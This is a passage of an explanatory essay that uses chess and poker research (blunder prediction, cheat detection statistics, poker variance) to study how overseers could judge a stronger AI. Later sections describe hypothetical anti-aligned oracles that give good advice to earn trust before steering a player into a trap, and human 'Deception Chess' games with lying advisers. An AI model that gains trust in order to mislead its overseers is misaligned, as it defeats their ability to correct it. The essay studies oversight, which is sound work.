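where β is the blunder potential and c is how strongly the player favours a sound move over a blunder. The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. At a blunder potential of 0.5, the formula gives a blunder rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for top players. At 0.9, the rates are about 38% and 8%. So a top player in a dangerous ending blunders more often than an amateur in a moderately difficult one.

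The raw figures show the same pattern. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3, even though many of the amateurs had only three minutes for the whole game. Among the amateurs, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised the blunder rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did.

Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether a player would blunder. They used 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 55% of the time when it had only the players' ratings, 53% when it had only the time left on the clock, and 75% when it had only the position's difficulty. Adding ratings and time to difficulty brought no improvement. Ratings were more useful when the researchers held the position fixed. In tests on 25 endings that people often misplay,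 ratings alone gave 62% accuracy.

This is compatible with the five-second experiment, where ratings accounted for 44% of the variation in error. Chassy and colleagues averaged each player's errors over 56 positions, which evens out the differences between positions, while Anderson and colleagues were predicting single moves. Small differences per move add up over a game. Over 40 independent moves, each with a blunder potential of 0.5, a top player would avoid blundering about two times in three, and an amateur about one time in thirteen. A highly rated overseer would likewise do much better over a long series of judgements, but their rating would be a weak guide to whether they will get a particular hard one right.

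In a few common endings, the stronger players blundered more often than the weaker ones. In the examples Anderson and colleagues show, the player had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up, so the blunder was not a deliberate gamble. Perhaps the stronger players were applying a rule of thumb that usually works, though nobody has tested that explanation.

The researchers also set a task closer to an overseer's. In an online quiz, 720 people from chess forums looked at pairs of endings, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and said in which of the two White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, so people have some sense of where a player is likely to go wrong. The prediction program was right 79% of the time, but it relied almost entirely on blunder potential, which it got from a tablebase. An overseer can't use that method on a problem that nobody has solved. The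 quiz also used amateurs' blunders, and a superhuman engine may make mistakes in quite different positions.

### Positions that are equal only for an engine

Tablebases show the result of perfect play, and engines estimate the result of very good play. People playing on from the same position may get a different result. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, measured this difference for 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluated as within 10 centipawns of equal after a deep search. Lichess players reached these positions 16.1 million times in Park's sample of games from October 2025. For each game, Park estimated White's expected score from the players' ratings and subtracted it from White's actual score. The average difference is the position's skew. If an equal evaluation meant equal chances for people, every skew would be zero apart from noise.

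To rule out noise, Park randomly split the players' accounts into two groups and measured the skews separately in each. Positions that favoured one side in the first group tended to favour the same side in the second. The pattern also held in games from June 2026, including games between accounts that had not appeared in the October data.

Most of the skews are small, with a median of about two percentage points of White's score, so the engine's evaluation is usually a fair guide to human results. But 71 positions had a skew of at least five points in the same direction in both groups. That is roughly what a player gains from a 50-point rating advantage. In one of Park's examples, the result was 18 points away from what the ratings predicted. Several of these positions come from sharp openings such as the Englund Gambit, but others are quiet, with no apparent tactics.

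The side with the worse results also thought for longer. In the 71 positions, it spent about 4.2 seconds on its move, compared with 2.5 seconds for the other side, after adjustment for the time limit and the stage of the game. Anderson and colleagues similarly found that in endings, players who spent longer on a move were more likely to blunder. People seem to slow down when they are in difficulty, so an overseer might treat their own hesitation as a warning, but an unreliable one because, as Park points out, a player can be in a lost position without noticing and spend no extra time.

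Park can't tell whether these positions are harder for one side to play or whether the players on the favoured side had studied them beforehand. Preparation would explain their quick replies just as well. The data are also mostly from blitz games, and the skews may be different in slower ones. Park has registered a further experiment that will assign players to positions at random, which should separate the effects of preparation and difficulty.

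Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, proposes a way to calculate how hard it would be for a person to make use of an evaluation. An engine's evaluation goes with a particular line of play, called the principal variation, in which both sides make the best moves the engine can find. At each turn, let Δ be the gap in centipawns between the best move and the second best. Barthelemy assumes that a player finds the best move with probability

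1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ is the smallest gap the player can reliably notice. He sets it at 10 centipawns for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. The entropy of the whole line, in bits, is the sum of log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)) over its turns. It is close to zero if every best move is obvious, and rises to one bit per turn if the player can only guess between two moves.

In a line of eight turns, four for each side, where the best move is always 50 centipawns better than the next, an expert finds each move about 99.3% of the time and the whole line about 95% of the time. A beginner finds each move 62% of the time and the whole line about 2% of the time. The beginner's entropy is 5.5 bits, above the four bits (equivalent to 16 equally likely outcomes) that Barthelemy treats as still manageable for a person.

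Barthelemy applied the formula to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. About 64% of the positions were within 100 centipawns of level, and experts most often faced more than four bits of entropy when the position was close to level. For beginners and intermediate players, lines that difficult were common across most of the range, even when one side was several pawns ahead. These results describe a model, since Barthelemy chose the values of Δ₀ from earlier research and did not check the entropies against mistakes that people made. But they suggest one reason why human results can differ from the evaluation.

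A correct evaluation can still lead a person to the wrong choice. Suppose a player must choose between two lines. The engine scores the first as level, but only if he finds eight difficult moves. The second leaves him 40 centipawns worse, but any sensible move will do. The engine correctly ranks the first line higher, but if the player will probably miss one of the eight moves, he should choose the second. Kasparov may have faced a similar gap between a position's evaluation and his practical chances when he resigned against Deep Blue.

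This could cause trouble when an overseer stops a stronger planner halfway through a plan. The plan may have been sound only if the planner finished it, and the overseer may be unable to continue it. Knowing who is winning would not be enough to foresee this, because the outcome depends on who makes the next moves.

### What players believe about their own strength

An overseer also needs to know how far to trust their own judgement. Chess players are unusually well placed to know this because they have a public rating that they can see change after every event. In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) asked 3,388 rated tournament players from 22 countries how strong they really were. The players had an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience, yet on average they placed their true strength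 89 Elo points above their rating.

By the Elo formula, a player who really was 89 points better than an opponent would expect to score about 0.63 per game. This agrees with another answer the players gave. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, players with average ratings expected to win six games in ten against someone with the same rating. About 60% of the participants thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

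Some of the overconfident players could have been right, because a rating changes only after games and so lags behind a player who is improving quickly. But when Heck and colleagues checked the ratings again a year later, only 11.3% of these players had reached the rating they had claimed to deserve. The extra year made that rating easier to reach, since the players had been describing their strength at the time of the survey. The check may still understate how many were right, because the ratings of those who played few games that year had little chance to catch up. Even so, with so few players reaching the rating they claimed, lag can't plausibly account for most of the 89 points.

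The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while the top-rated players were well calibrated. David Dunning, one of the psychologists who first described this pattern, explains in APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* that people who lack expertise also lack the expertise to recognise this. Most of the low-rated chess players must have known their ratings, but they did not fully accept what the ratings implied.

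In an older study, *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) surveyed players just before a one-day tournament in Sintra, Portugal, in 2005. Each player predicted what percentage of the field they would finish above. An exact forecast earned ten euros, and the payment fell with the square of the error, reaching zero at four percentage points. The 60 players who answered overestimated their finish by about 7 percentage points on average.

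A list of the players and their ratings was posted at the entrance, and the players had a good idea of where they stood. Their estimates of how many opponents had lower ratings correlated at 0.87 with the true figures. But they did not make full use of this knowledge in their forecasts. Park and Santos-Pinto could predict the results better when they combined a player's forecast with that estimate than when they used the forecast alone. Here too, stronger players made smaller errors, by about 3 percentage points for each additional 100 rating points, after allowing for tournament experience.

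Park and Santos-Pinto ran the same survey at two poker tournaments in California, where players overestimated their finish by 10 and 7 percentage points. Players' forecasts were almost unrelated to their results in poker but tracked them reasonably well in chess. Chess involves less luck and poker players have no public ratings, so either difference could explain this. The samples may also be skewed, because people who overrate themselves may be more willing to pay an entry fee, and about a third of the players at Sintra did not take part in the survey. *Unskilled and optimistic* similarly reports that bridge players who knew how they compared with others still made overconfident predictions.

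Overestimating oneself by 89 points makes little difference against a superhuman engine whose rating is known. A human rated 2850 who believes her true strength is 2939 will expect to score about 0.022 per game against an engine rated 3600, instead of 0.013, and she still knows that she will lose. The error is more serious when nobody has measured the gap. An overseer of an AI system usually has no rating for either side, and if tournament players discount ratings they see every month, people without ratings may misjudge their strength by more. Chess surveys can't show how large that error is, because they only cover people who have ratings.

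### Estimates during a game

Neither a five-second test nor a survey measures what players believe during a game. Asking people to estimate their chances throughout games against a far stronger engine would most directly test whether they can tell that a stronger planner is beating them, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

How professionals play when ahead or behind gives some indirect evidence. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 moves from about 2,000 professional games played at slow time limits. For every position, an engine restricted to roughly human strength also chose a move, and a much stronger engine scored both moves. Comparing the scores shows whether the human played better or worse than expected for a player of similar strength in that position.

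Professionals' departures from the restricted engine's choices made their play worse when they were ahead, but were more often improvements when they were behind. They also moved faster when they were far ahead or far behind. Both patterns suggest that they had some idea of who was winning and responded to it. The drop in quality when ahead resembles Lee's complacency in game 5.

The evidence is indirect because Zegners and colleagues used an engine to measure who was ahead and did not ask the players. A player may defend well because the threats are obvious, without having any view of the likely result. The players also faced other professionals. Against people, a player can learn something from ordinary signs of trouble, such as a lost piece or an exposed king, but a superhuman engine may build a winning advantage long before any of these appear.

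A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask players at regular intervals, for example every ten moves, to estimate their chances of winning, drawing and losing, and to judge which side has the better position. They could then compare the answers with the result and with the evaluation of a second engine not involved in the game. They would have to conceal the opponent's strength so that players couldn't predict a loss from reputation alone. They should also include some games against opponents of equal strength so that players who are always pessimistic don't score well. The questions could affect the results, since answering them would probably make players study the position more carefully.

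## Recognising a stronger opponent from its moves or from the results

An experiment at Delft University of Technology did conceal the opponent, but it did not ask players to estimate their chances. Eisma and colleagues had 24 chess players each play eight five-minute games against an unseen opponent. After each game, they asked the player whether the opponent had been a human or an engine. The player could judge only from the opponent's moves and the course of the game.

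### Human or engine?

Each participant faced each of four opponents twice. One was human, the same man every time, with a rating equivalent to about 1136 in Lichess blitz. The second was Maia, a neural network trained on millions of Lichess games to predict the move a human of a given level would play. It does no tree search and makes human-like mistakes. The version used in the study imitates players rated around 1100. The other two were Stockfish 16 at full strength and Stockfish 16 at level 4 of 20, where it is designed to sometimes pick a lower-ranked move. The participants' average rating was 1564 on the same Lichess scale.

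The researchers tried to remove the obvious clues to whether an opponent was a human or an engine. Every game began at move 10, from a quiet and roughly level position, so nobody could recognise an engine by its opening. Engines often reply instantly, so the experimenter waited about ten seconds before playing each of the opponent's moves, whether a human or an engine had chosen it. Participants knew that their main task was to identify the opponent, and that they might not meet equal numbers of humans and engines.

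| Opponent | Games called "engine" | Games called "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 34 |
| Maia | 15 | 33 |
| Weakened Stockfish | 30 | 18 |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 36 | 12 |

Participants recognised full-strength Stockfish, rated above 3600, in 75% of its games. In the rest they took it for a human, even though they were nearly always losing by the end. They could not tell Maia from the human. Over the whole experiment they were right in 115 of 192 games, or 60%. Someone who always answered "engine" would have been right 75% of the time, but the participants had no way of knowing that three of their four opponents were engines.

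They were about equally confident against every opponent, though slightly more so against full-strength Stockfish. They therefore could not tell from their confidence that they were usually wrong about Maia.

Mistakes were a poor clue because participants interpreted them in opposite ways. Those who correctly identified the human mentioned his blunders and missed tactics, but those who called him an engine also mentioned simple mistakes, because they took him for a weak engine. While thinking aloud, participants made remarks such as "strange" and "weird" most often about weakened Stockfish, yet some decided it was human because it had missed a checkmate.

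Stronger players seemed better at recognising Stockfish and worse at recognising Maia. The correlation between a participant's rating and answering "human" was −0.37 for full-strength Stockfish and 0.38 for Maia. Neither is statistically significant. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in either direction to pass the usual 5% test. If the Maia result is real, a plausible explanation from Eisma and colleagues is that stronger players are better at recognising human-like moves but did not realise that an engine could play them.

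Participants were better at judging how strong their opponent was. They judged full-strength Stockfish to be the strongest, and participants with higher ratings found the human and Maia weaker than lower-rated participants did (correlations of −0.43 and −0.54, both significant).

The researchers acknowledge a problem with the main result. A participant who followed the rule "if it beats me, it's an engine" would have produced much the same table without noticing anything about how Stockfish plays. The only human opponent was rated more than 400 points below the average participant, so nobody lost to a strong human. If a master had played some of the games, participants might have called her an engine too. Participants' verdicts on Maia and the human, the only two opponents of similar strength, were almost identical.

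The rule would work well for the best player in the world, because any opponent who clearly outplays him is almost certainly not human. Other players couldn't use it to tell an engine from a stronger human. It also works too late for an overseer, who would have to lose before learning that the other side was stronger.

### How often an "engine" verdict is right

Engines were common in the experiment. Suppose instead that one in every hundred of an online player's opponents is an engine, and that the player judges them as accurately as the Delft participants judged full-strength Stockfish and the human. Out of 4,800 opponents, 48 would be engines and 4,752 would be people. The player would correctly identify 36 of the engines, but would also mistake 1,386 people for engines (14 in every 48). Only 36 of the player's 1,422 "engine" verdicts would be right, or about 2.5%.

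The verdict still raises the probability that the opponent is an engine from 1% to 2.5%, multiplying the odds by 36/14, or about 2.6. Five independent "engine" verdicts on the same opponent would bring the probability to a little over 50%. Five verdicts from one person would raise it less, since someone who mistakes an opponent's style for an engine's once will probably do it again. Against an engine like Maia, each "engine" verdict multiplies the odds by only 15/14, so the player would learn almost nothing even from a long series.

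An overseer has the same difficulty if an AI system seldom tries to outmanoeuvre them, because most alarms will be false unless the overseer's false-alarm rate is very low. The Delft participants' false-alarm rate was 29%.

### Spotting engine help

Players also face human opponents who receive occasional moves from an engine. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, found that in games between engines, a few moves from a much stronger engine markedly improve the weaker one's results. Players therefore have good reason to want to know when an opponent is getting this kind of help.

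David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist at the University of Queensland, tested whether players can tell when an opponent is getting help from an engine. In a private online tournament, eight players rated from about 1700 to 2300 played 56 games without knowing whom they were facing. Before each round, the organisers told some of them that they would receive Stockfish's suggestions at critical moments. Von Hippel, who ran the study with Smerdon, describes the scoring in *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*. After the tournament, players could accuse any of their opponents of cheating. They gained a point for a correct accusation and lost one for a false accusation, so it made sense to accuse only when cheating seemed more likely than not. Prize money depended on their total points.

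PedroPinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that 69% of the accusations were correct. This figure probably overstates how well the players can spot cheating, because they could choose to accuse only when they felt surest.

The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made. Players were no more suspicious when their opponent played more engine moves or when the rating gap was larger. Smerdon suspects that people partly want to blame someone else for a bad game. Tournament players also tend to overrate themselves, which would make a loss seem stranger than it was.

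Part of this may have a more innocent explanation. A strong opponent sets difficult problems, and people blunder more in difficult positions, so a player's own mistakes are some evidence of the opponent's strength. But they are just as much evidence of tiredness or bad luck with the opening.

The researchers then put games from the tournament into an online survey, with roughly equal numbers of assisted and unassisted players. Each participant saw seven games and judged whether a particular player had cheated in each one. They were shown the players' approximate ratings, a graph of the engine's evaluation and the time spent on each move, and they could analyse the games with their own engine. More than 4,000 people with verified ratings took part, and they were right about 54% of the time. Players with over ten years' experience were right 58% of the time. Fabiano Caruana, one of the best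 players in the world, judged three of his seven games correctly.

Von Hippel counted over 10,000 survey participants, 45 of whom got all seven games right. If 10,000 people answered by tossing a coin, we would expect about 78 to get all seven right. Some participants may not have finished the survey, but these results show no sign of a small group with a special talent for the task.

A Spanish experiment shows how much suspicion depends on what people expect. Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez, in *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, paired 24 players rated 2100 to 2500 for two-game matches. Some played unaided, some had an engine throughout, and some could ask for its help three times. Interviews afterwards showed that only one unaided player had suspected his opponent of using an engine. The players assumed that everyone in a scientific experiment was playing under the same conditions, so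 those who had an engine were more inclined to suspect opponents who had none.

The findings are preliminary and come from interviews, but the unaided players were strong, and some were playing against a superhuman engine with a person moving its pieces. Odd moves, uneven play and erratic timing aroused suspicion in some games, but most of the unaided players seem to have explained such signs away or never looked for them. An overseer who assumes that a system has no hidden advantage could easily do the same.

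In both experiments, players who thought they were facing an engine played worse. Smerdon's players reported feeling powerless, and the effect carried over into later games. The players who received engine moves also did worse on the moves they had to find themselves, because they were distracted and felt guilty.

### Comparing hundreds of moves with an engine's choices

Statistical methods detect engine play better than people do because they combine evidence from many moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, developed the best-known method, which FIDE uses to investigate cheating. For each position in a player's games, it estimates how likely an honest player with the same rating would be to choose the engine's top move.

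The model contains almost no chess knowledge. According to *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, it uses the engine's scores for the possible moves and a few numbers that describe the player's skill. As in Barthelemy's model, players are more likely to find the best move when it is much better than the alternatives. In an interview for Data Skeptic's *Detecting Cheating in Chess*, Regan compares each position to a many-sided die, with each move painted on a share of the faces equal to its probability.

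Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, set out the calculation. Let r be the probability that an honest player would choose the engine's first move in a given position. Adding up r over all the positions gives the expected number of matches. The surprise in the actual number is

z = (actual matches − expected matches) / √(sum of r(1 − r)).

The denominator is the standard deviation, which is the typical size of the difference that chance would produce. For 100 positions where r is 0.5, the sum is 25 and the standard deviation is 5, the same as for 100 coin tosses. A player with 65 matches instead of the expected 50 has a z of 3, which an honest player would reach about once in 741 attempts.

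The method needs many moves because even weak players often choose the same move as the engine. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, reports that a player rated 1400 matches Stockfish 16 on 39% of moves, a player rated 2100 on about 50%, and a player rated 2800 on only 61%.

If a player rated 2100 started playing like one rated 2800, they would match the reference engine on about 18 of a game's 30 counted moves instead of 15. The standard deviation for 30 moves is about 2.7, so the average z is only 1.2, and an honest player would do at least that well in roughly one game out of nine. The difference in matches grows in proportion to the number of moves, n, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of n, so the average z is about 0.22 × √n. It reaches 2.5 after about 130 moves and 5 after about 520, or some 17 games. Someone who copied an engine on every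 move and matched the reference engine 90% of the time would reach 5 in about 40 moves.

Regan treats a z-score of 2.5 as the minimum for statistical evidence to count strongly alongside other evidence, and 5 as the level at which it might be enough on its own. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, a set of lecture slides, gives 50 moves as a comfortable sample and 100 as the preferred number for a first screening.

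That first screening compares a player with broad averages for their rating. If the result looks suspicious, a slower test examines the particular positions the player faced. Most often, many of those positions turn out to have had an obvious best move, which explains the high number of matches with the engine's moves.

Very unusual results turn up by chance when somebody checks enough players. An honest player has about a 1 in 31,575 chance of getting a z-score of 4 or more, and FIDE prize events produce nearly 100,000 results a year, so about three honest players a year should reach it. In 2023 Regan's screening gave a score equivalent to a z-score of 5 to a player rated in the 1400s who had taken four points out of nine.

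The base-rate problem in the Delft figures also applies here, though this test is far more accurate. Regan estimates that about one player in 10,000 cheats in face-to-face chess and one in 50 online. If the test catches every cheat, a player with a z of 4 is about three times as likely to be cheating as to be innocent in face-to-face play, and more than 600 times as likely online.

Checking a player again after every game creates more chances for a false alarm. Turk and Polson propose a running score that allows for this. The score starts at 1, and each game multiplies it by a number above 1 if the game looks unlike the player's honest games and below 1 if it looks typical. For an honest player the multiplier averages at most 1, so the score has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the monitoring continues. In simulations, none of 400 honest players reached 100 in matches of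 up to 60 games, while players who relied heavily on an engine typically reached it in 14 games. Turk and Polson found that a single game was only weakly informative.

Regan's approach lets an overseer recognise superhuman play without understanding it, but it needs a good record of normal play and an engine to compare the moves with. The engine can be somewhat weaker than the players it measures. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which compares teams of humans and computers with computers playing alone, used an analysis program that spent much less time on each move than the players had, and argues that it could still detect differences in overall quality. If the program were much weaker, a difference between its choice and the player's would be hard to interpret, because the player's move might be a mistake or an improvement that the program can't find.

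### When luck hides the difference

In chess, results alone can quickly show that an opponent is stronger. An opponent of equal strength would win five games in a row at most one time in 32, so a player who loses five straight games to a stranger has fairly good evidence that the stranger is better. In games with an element of chance, getting evidence this good can take many thousands of rounds.

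Poker is the best-studied example. In Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with up to five cards that everyone can see. The game has four rounds of betting, and a player can win by having the best cards at the end or by betting until everyone else gives up. Players measure winnings in multiples of the big blind, a compulsory bet that one player makes at the start of each hand.

A single move reveals even less in poker than in chess. Facebook AI explains in its account of the poker program Pluribus that bluffing occasionally can work well, but a player who always bluffs becomes predictable and loses money. Whether a bluff was good therefore depends on what the player does in other hands, which an opponent can't tell from a single hand. Conventional wisdom can also mislead. Professionals generally consider it a mistake to open the betting in a new round after calling in the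 previous one, but Pluribus does this much more often than they do.

Two programs from Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, where players can bet as much as they have. Libratus played the two-player game against four specialists in January 2017. Pluribus played the six-player game in 2019, first as a single copy against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of thirteen. Five copies then played against one professional, either Darren Elias or Chris Ferguson, who each played 5,000 hands.

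| Match | Hands | Program's margin (big blinds per hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four professionals | 120,000 | 0.147 | About 0.04 |
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.015 |

The standard error is the typical amount by which luck shifts the average margin. The standard error for Libratus is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.0002. Libratus had the clearest lead, a combined $1.8 million in chips with a big blind of $100, according to Sandholm and Brown (2023), in *Science AMA Series*. Pluribus's results were closer. Its margin against Ferguson was 0.025 with a standard error of 0.020, so luck could easily explain it.

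The professionals' beliefs during play are harder to establish. The Gradient's *Libratus* describes the program's superiority as clear after only a few days, but that judgement is based on the scores, not on the players' opinions. Elias helped to train Pluribus by playing against its bots at four tables and telling the researchers when it made a mistake. Smithsonian Magazine quotes his recollection that it went from mediocre to world-class "in a matter of days and weeks", which he found "pretty scary". So a professional who played the program regularly could tell that it was improving quickly. He also knew what he was playing against and was looking for its errors, which most players in the experiments on cheating were not.

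Libratus also changed during its match. Each night it computed better replies to some of the bet sizes that the professionals had used most. By probing for weaknesses, the professionals revealed which gaps to close, so a weakness they found one day might be gone the next.

### How many hands it takes

The number of hands needed depends on how large the stronger player's edge is and how much the results vary. Suppose that the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of s big blinds. The average over n independent hands then has a standard error of s/√n. By the usual 95% standard, an edge is distinguishable from luck when it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero:

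edge = 1.96 × s / √n.

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 × s / edge)².

Assuming an edge of 0.05 big blinds per hand and a standard deviation of 10, it takes about 154,000 hands for the 95% margin of error to shrink to the size of the edge (1.96 × 10 / 0.05, squared). The four professionals who faced Libratus each played about 1,500 hands a day. At that pace, one person would need more than 100 days.

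After 154,000 hands, the average result will still fall short of the threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the edge requires about 314,000 hands, because the 1.96 in the formula has to rise to about 2.8.

After 154,000 hands, the losing player has lost about 7,700 big blinds on average. Halving the opponent's edge would halve the loss per hand but quadruple the number of hands needed to detect it, so the total loss would double. A system with a slight advantage in a noisy setting may therefore do more damage before an overseer notices than one with a large advantage.

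The formula fits the Libratus match reasonably well. A standard error of 0.04 over 120,000 hands implies a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand. With an edge of 0.147 big blinds per hand, the formula gives an n of about 34,000 hands. By pooling their results, the four professionals would have reached that number by the sixth day. A professional who looked only at their own results would have needed about 23 days, longer than the 20-day match.

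### Removing some of the luck

Researchers can shorten the wait by removing some of the luck from the results. Suppose two players each put 100 big blinds into the pot with one card to come, and one of them has an 80% chance of winning. That player will gain or lose 100, but their average gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, so a researcher can record 60 whichever card appears. Over many hands, this removes the variation caused by the last card without changing the average.

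The Pluribus researchers used a more general technique called AIVAT. When the dealer turns over a card, AIVAT estimates how much that card helped the program compared with the average of all the cards that could have come, and subtracts that amount from the result. It can also correct for luck in the program's own random choices, because the researchers know how likely the program was to make each one.

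The correction greatly reduces the number of hands needed. Pluribus's standard error of 0.025 over 10,000 hands implies a corrected standard deviation of 2.5 big blinds per hand. Replacing the assumed 10 in the earlier calculation with 2.5 cuts the number of hands needed to detect an edge of 0.05 from 154,000 to about 9,600, close to the length of the match. Pluribus's margin of 0.048 was a borderline result, at 1.92 standard errors above zero, just below the two-sided threshold of 1.96. The researchers counted it as significant because they used a one-sided test, which checks only whether the program was ahead and has a lower threshold.

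This correction requires information that a player at the table doesn't have. The researchers needed the hidden cards, the probability of each card that could have been dealt, an estimate of what each situation was worth, and the probability the program gave to each of its possible actions. They didn't have these action probabilities for the humans, so they could not correct the professionals' individual results in the same way or say with confidence which professionals in the five-player group had done well or badly.

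The estimates of a situation's value don't have to be accurate, and could even come from the program under examination. Because the method compares each card with the average over all possible cards, the corrections cancel out in the long run, and a poor estimate only leaves more of the luck in place. AlphaGo's misjudgement in game 4 against Lee Sedol was more dangerous because DeepMind's staff were using its estimate directly to tell who was winning. But the corrections cancel out only if the true probabilities of the chance events are known. They are known for a deck of cards, but an overseer trying to separate skill from luck in an AI system's business decisions would have to estimate them, and errors could make the system look better or worse than it is.

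## Taking advice from stronger players who may be lying

A player who can't judge a position alone could ask a stronger player. In simulations by Keren, where a strong engine advised a weaker one, advice on a single well-timed move raised the weaker engine's average score from 0.51 to as much as 0.71, and advice on two moves raised it to 0.82. The advice was always honest, and the weaker engine always followed it. But an overseer who asks a stronger AI system for advice may not know whether the advice is honest.

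### A helper or a saboteur

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess to study this problem. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can affect the world only by sending messages. At the start of a game, the player is randomly assigned either a friendly oracle, whose goal is for the player to win, or an anti-aligned one, whose goal is for the player to lose. Both oracles play much better than the player. The player knows the odds of getting each type but not which one they were assigned.

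Miller and colleagues set the odds so that a player who always follows the advice does worse than one who always ignores it. Suppose that the player and the opponent are equally strong, and that a friendly oracle would raise the player's expected score from 0.5 to 0.99 while an anti-aligned one would lower it to zero. Following every suggestion is then better than ignoring them all only if the oracle has a more than 50.5% chance of being friendly. Below that, the player can gain from the oracle only by telling good advice from bad. The experiment would measure how low the chance of a friendly oracle can go before the player should ignore all advice. A threshold of 20% would be more encouraging for oversight than one of 40%.

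Training the oracles would take millions of games, so the player would also be a program at first, though humans could replace it later. The player, the opponent and both oracles would learn through self-play, as AlphaZero did. The opponent would train separately so that it never learned to take the oracles into account. To see whether the advice has any effect, the experimenter would ask for the player's move before showing the advice, then let the player keep that move or switch to a suggested one.

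The experimenter could vary how much an oracle may say, from a single move to several moves with reasons, and whether the player may ask questions. The player could also hear from several oracles at once, most of them anti-aligned, without knowing which oracle gave which advice. In one version, the oracles debate each other in front of the player.

A player should sometimes follow advice they cannot judge. If one of ten doors hides a prize and the player may open only one, they should follow the oracle's advice if it has more than a 10% chance of being friendly. A chess player in a nearly hopeless position also has little to lose by following advice. Miller and colleagues suggest tracking the player's estimated chance of winning, because a desperate player may follow advice without trusting it.

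Another game with doors shows when an oracle can earn trust. The player opens two doors, and the oracle suggests one each time. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle starts by suggesting the great prize. An anti-aligned oracle would never do this, because the trust it gained would be worth less than the prize it gave away, so a player who finds the great prize by following the first suggestion can safely follow the second. This changes if the game also has a trap that does far more harm than the great prize does good, and that works only if the player opens its door second. The anti-aligned oracle would then give away the great prize to get the player into the trap, so good advice in the first round no longer proves that the oracle is friendly.

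Chess is closer to the game with the trap, because one bad move can undo twenty good ones. Suppose a friendly oracle always suggests good moves, and an anti-aligned one does so 90% of the time while it waits for an opportunity. Ten good suggestions in a row multiply the odds that the oracle is friendly by 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.9. A player who began at even odds would then be only 74% sure that the oracle is friendly.

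Both oracles would need to understand human psychology as well as chess. The best move can look strange to a person, so a friendly oracle may have to recommend a weaker move that the player will accept. An anti-aligned oracle would need to recommend moves that look good and fail only several turns later. If it gives too much good advice first, the player may reach a position that is easy to win without help.

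### Two games with human advisers

In late 2023, members of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, tried a version of this with human advisers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, had suggested testing whether advice from three experts helps someone play better chess when two of the experts are lying. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which Zane was the honest adviser. The opponent was meant to be stronger than the player and weaker than the advisers. In this game and a second one, the advisers discussed the moves with the player over Discord, a chat service.

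| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, very roughly 800–900 on the US Chess Federation scale | Max, new to chess |
| Honest adviser | Zane | Conor |
| Deceptive advisers | Aphyer and Adam | Blake and Henri |
| Advisers' strength | Very roughly 1500–1600 on the same scale | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, listed at 1600 on Chess.com; Zane's estimate is 1200–1300 on the federation scale | Komodo 10, listed at 1400 on Chess.com, also probably too high |
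| Time allowed | 3 hours, of which they used about 2.5 | 3 hours, of which they used a little over 2 |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |
| Player's verdict on the advisers | 70% confident that Aphyer was honest | Sure that Blake was lying, later 90% confident about Henri |

Zane roughly estimated that Alex would have scored about 0.09 points per game against Komodo 12 without help, and that one of the advisers would have scored about 0.85. He thought the gap between Alex and the advisers was too small to find an opponent that would reliably beat Alex and lose to the advisers.

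An honest adviser can protect a player only from the lies that the adviser detects. In game 1, Aphyer and Adam began with good suggestions to gain Alex's trust. On move 17, Adam suggested a pawn advance that became White's first big mistake. Zane, the honest adviser, had looked at two replies and thought White did well after both, but he missed the one that Komodo played.

The most revealing decision came on move 21. Zane honestly recommended putting the queen on d5, an active square in the centre. Aphyer also believed this was the best move, but tried to mislead Alex by arguing that Black might trap the queen there and that Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex chose the quieter d3. An engine check afterwards showed that Black really could have trapped the queen on d5. Aphyer's made-up warning had accidentally saved Alex from a serious blunder, and Alex came to trust Aphyer more.

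On move 30 Zane recommended a pawn advance, a sacrifice that would have simplified the position into a winning ending. Everyone found it suspicious, and Alex played something else. Alex still won, because Komodo had already given away a pawn and made other simple mistakes. Aphyer had planned to betray him later and thought about 15 more moves would have been enough.

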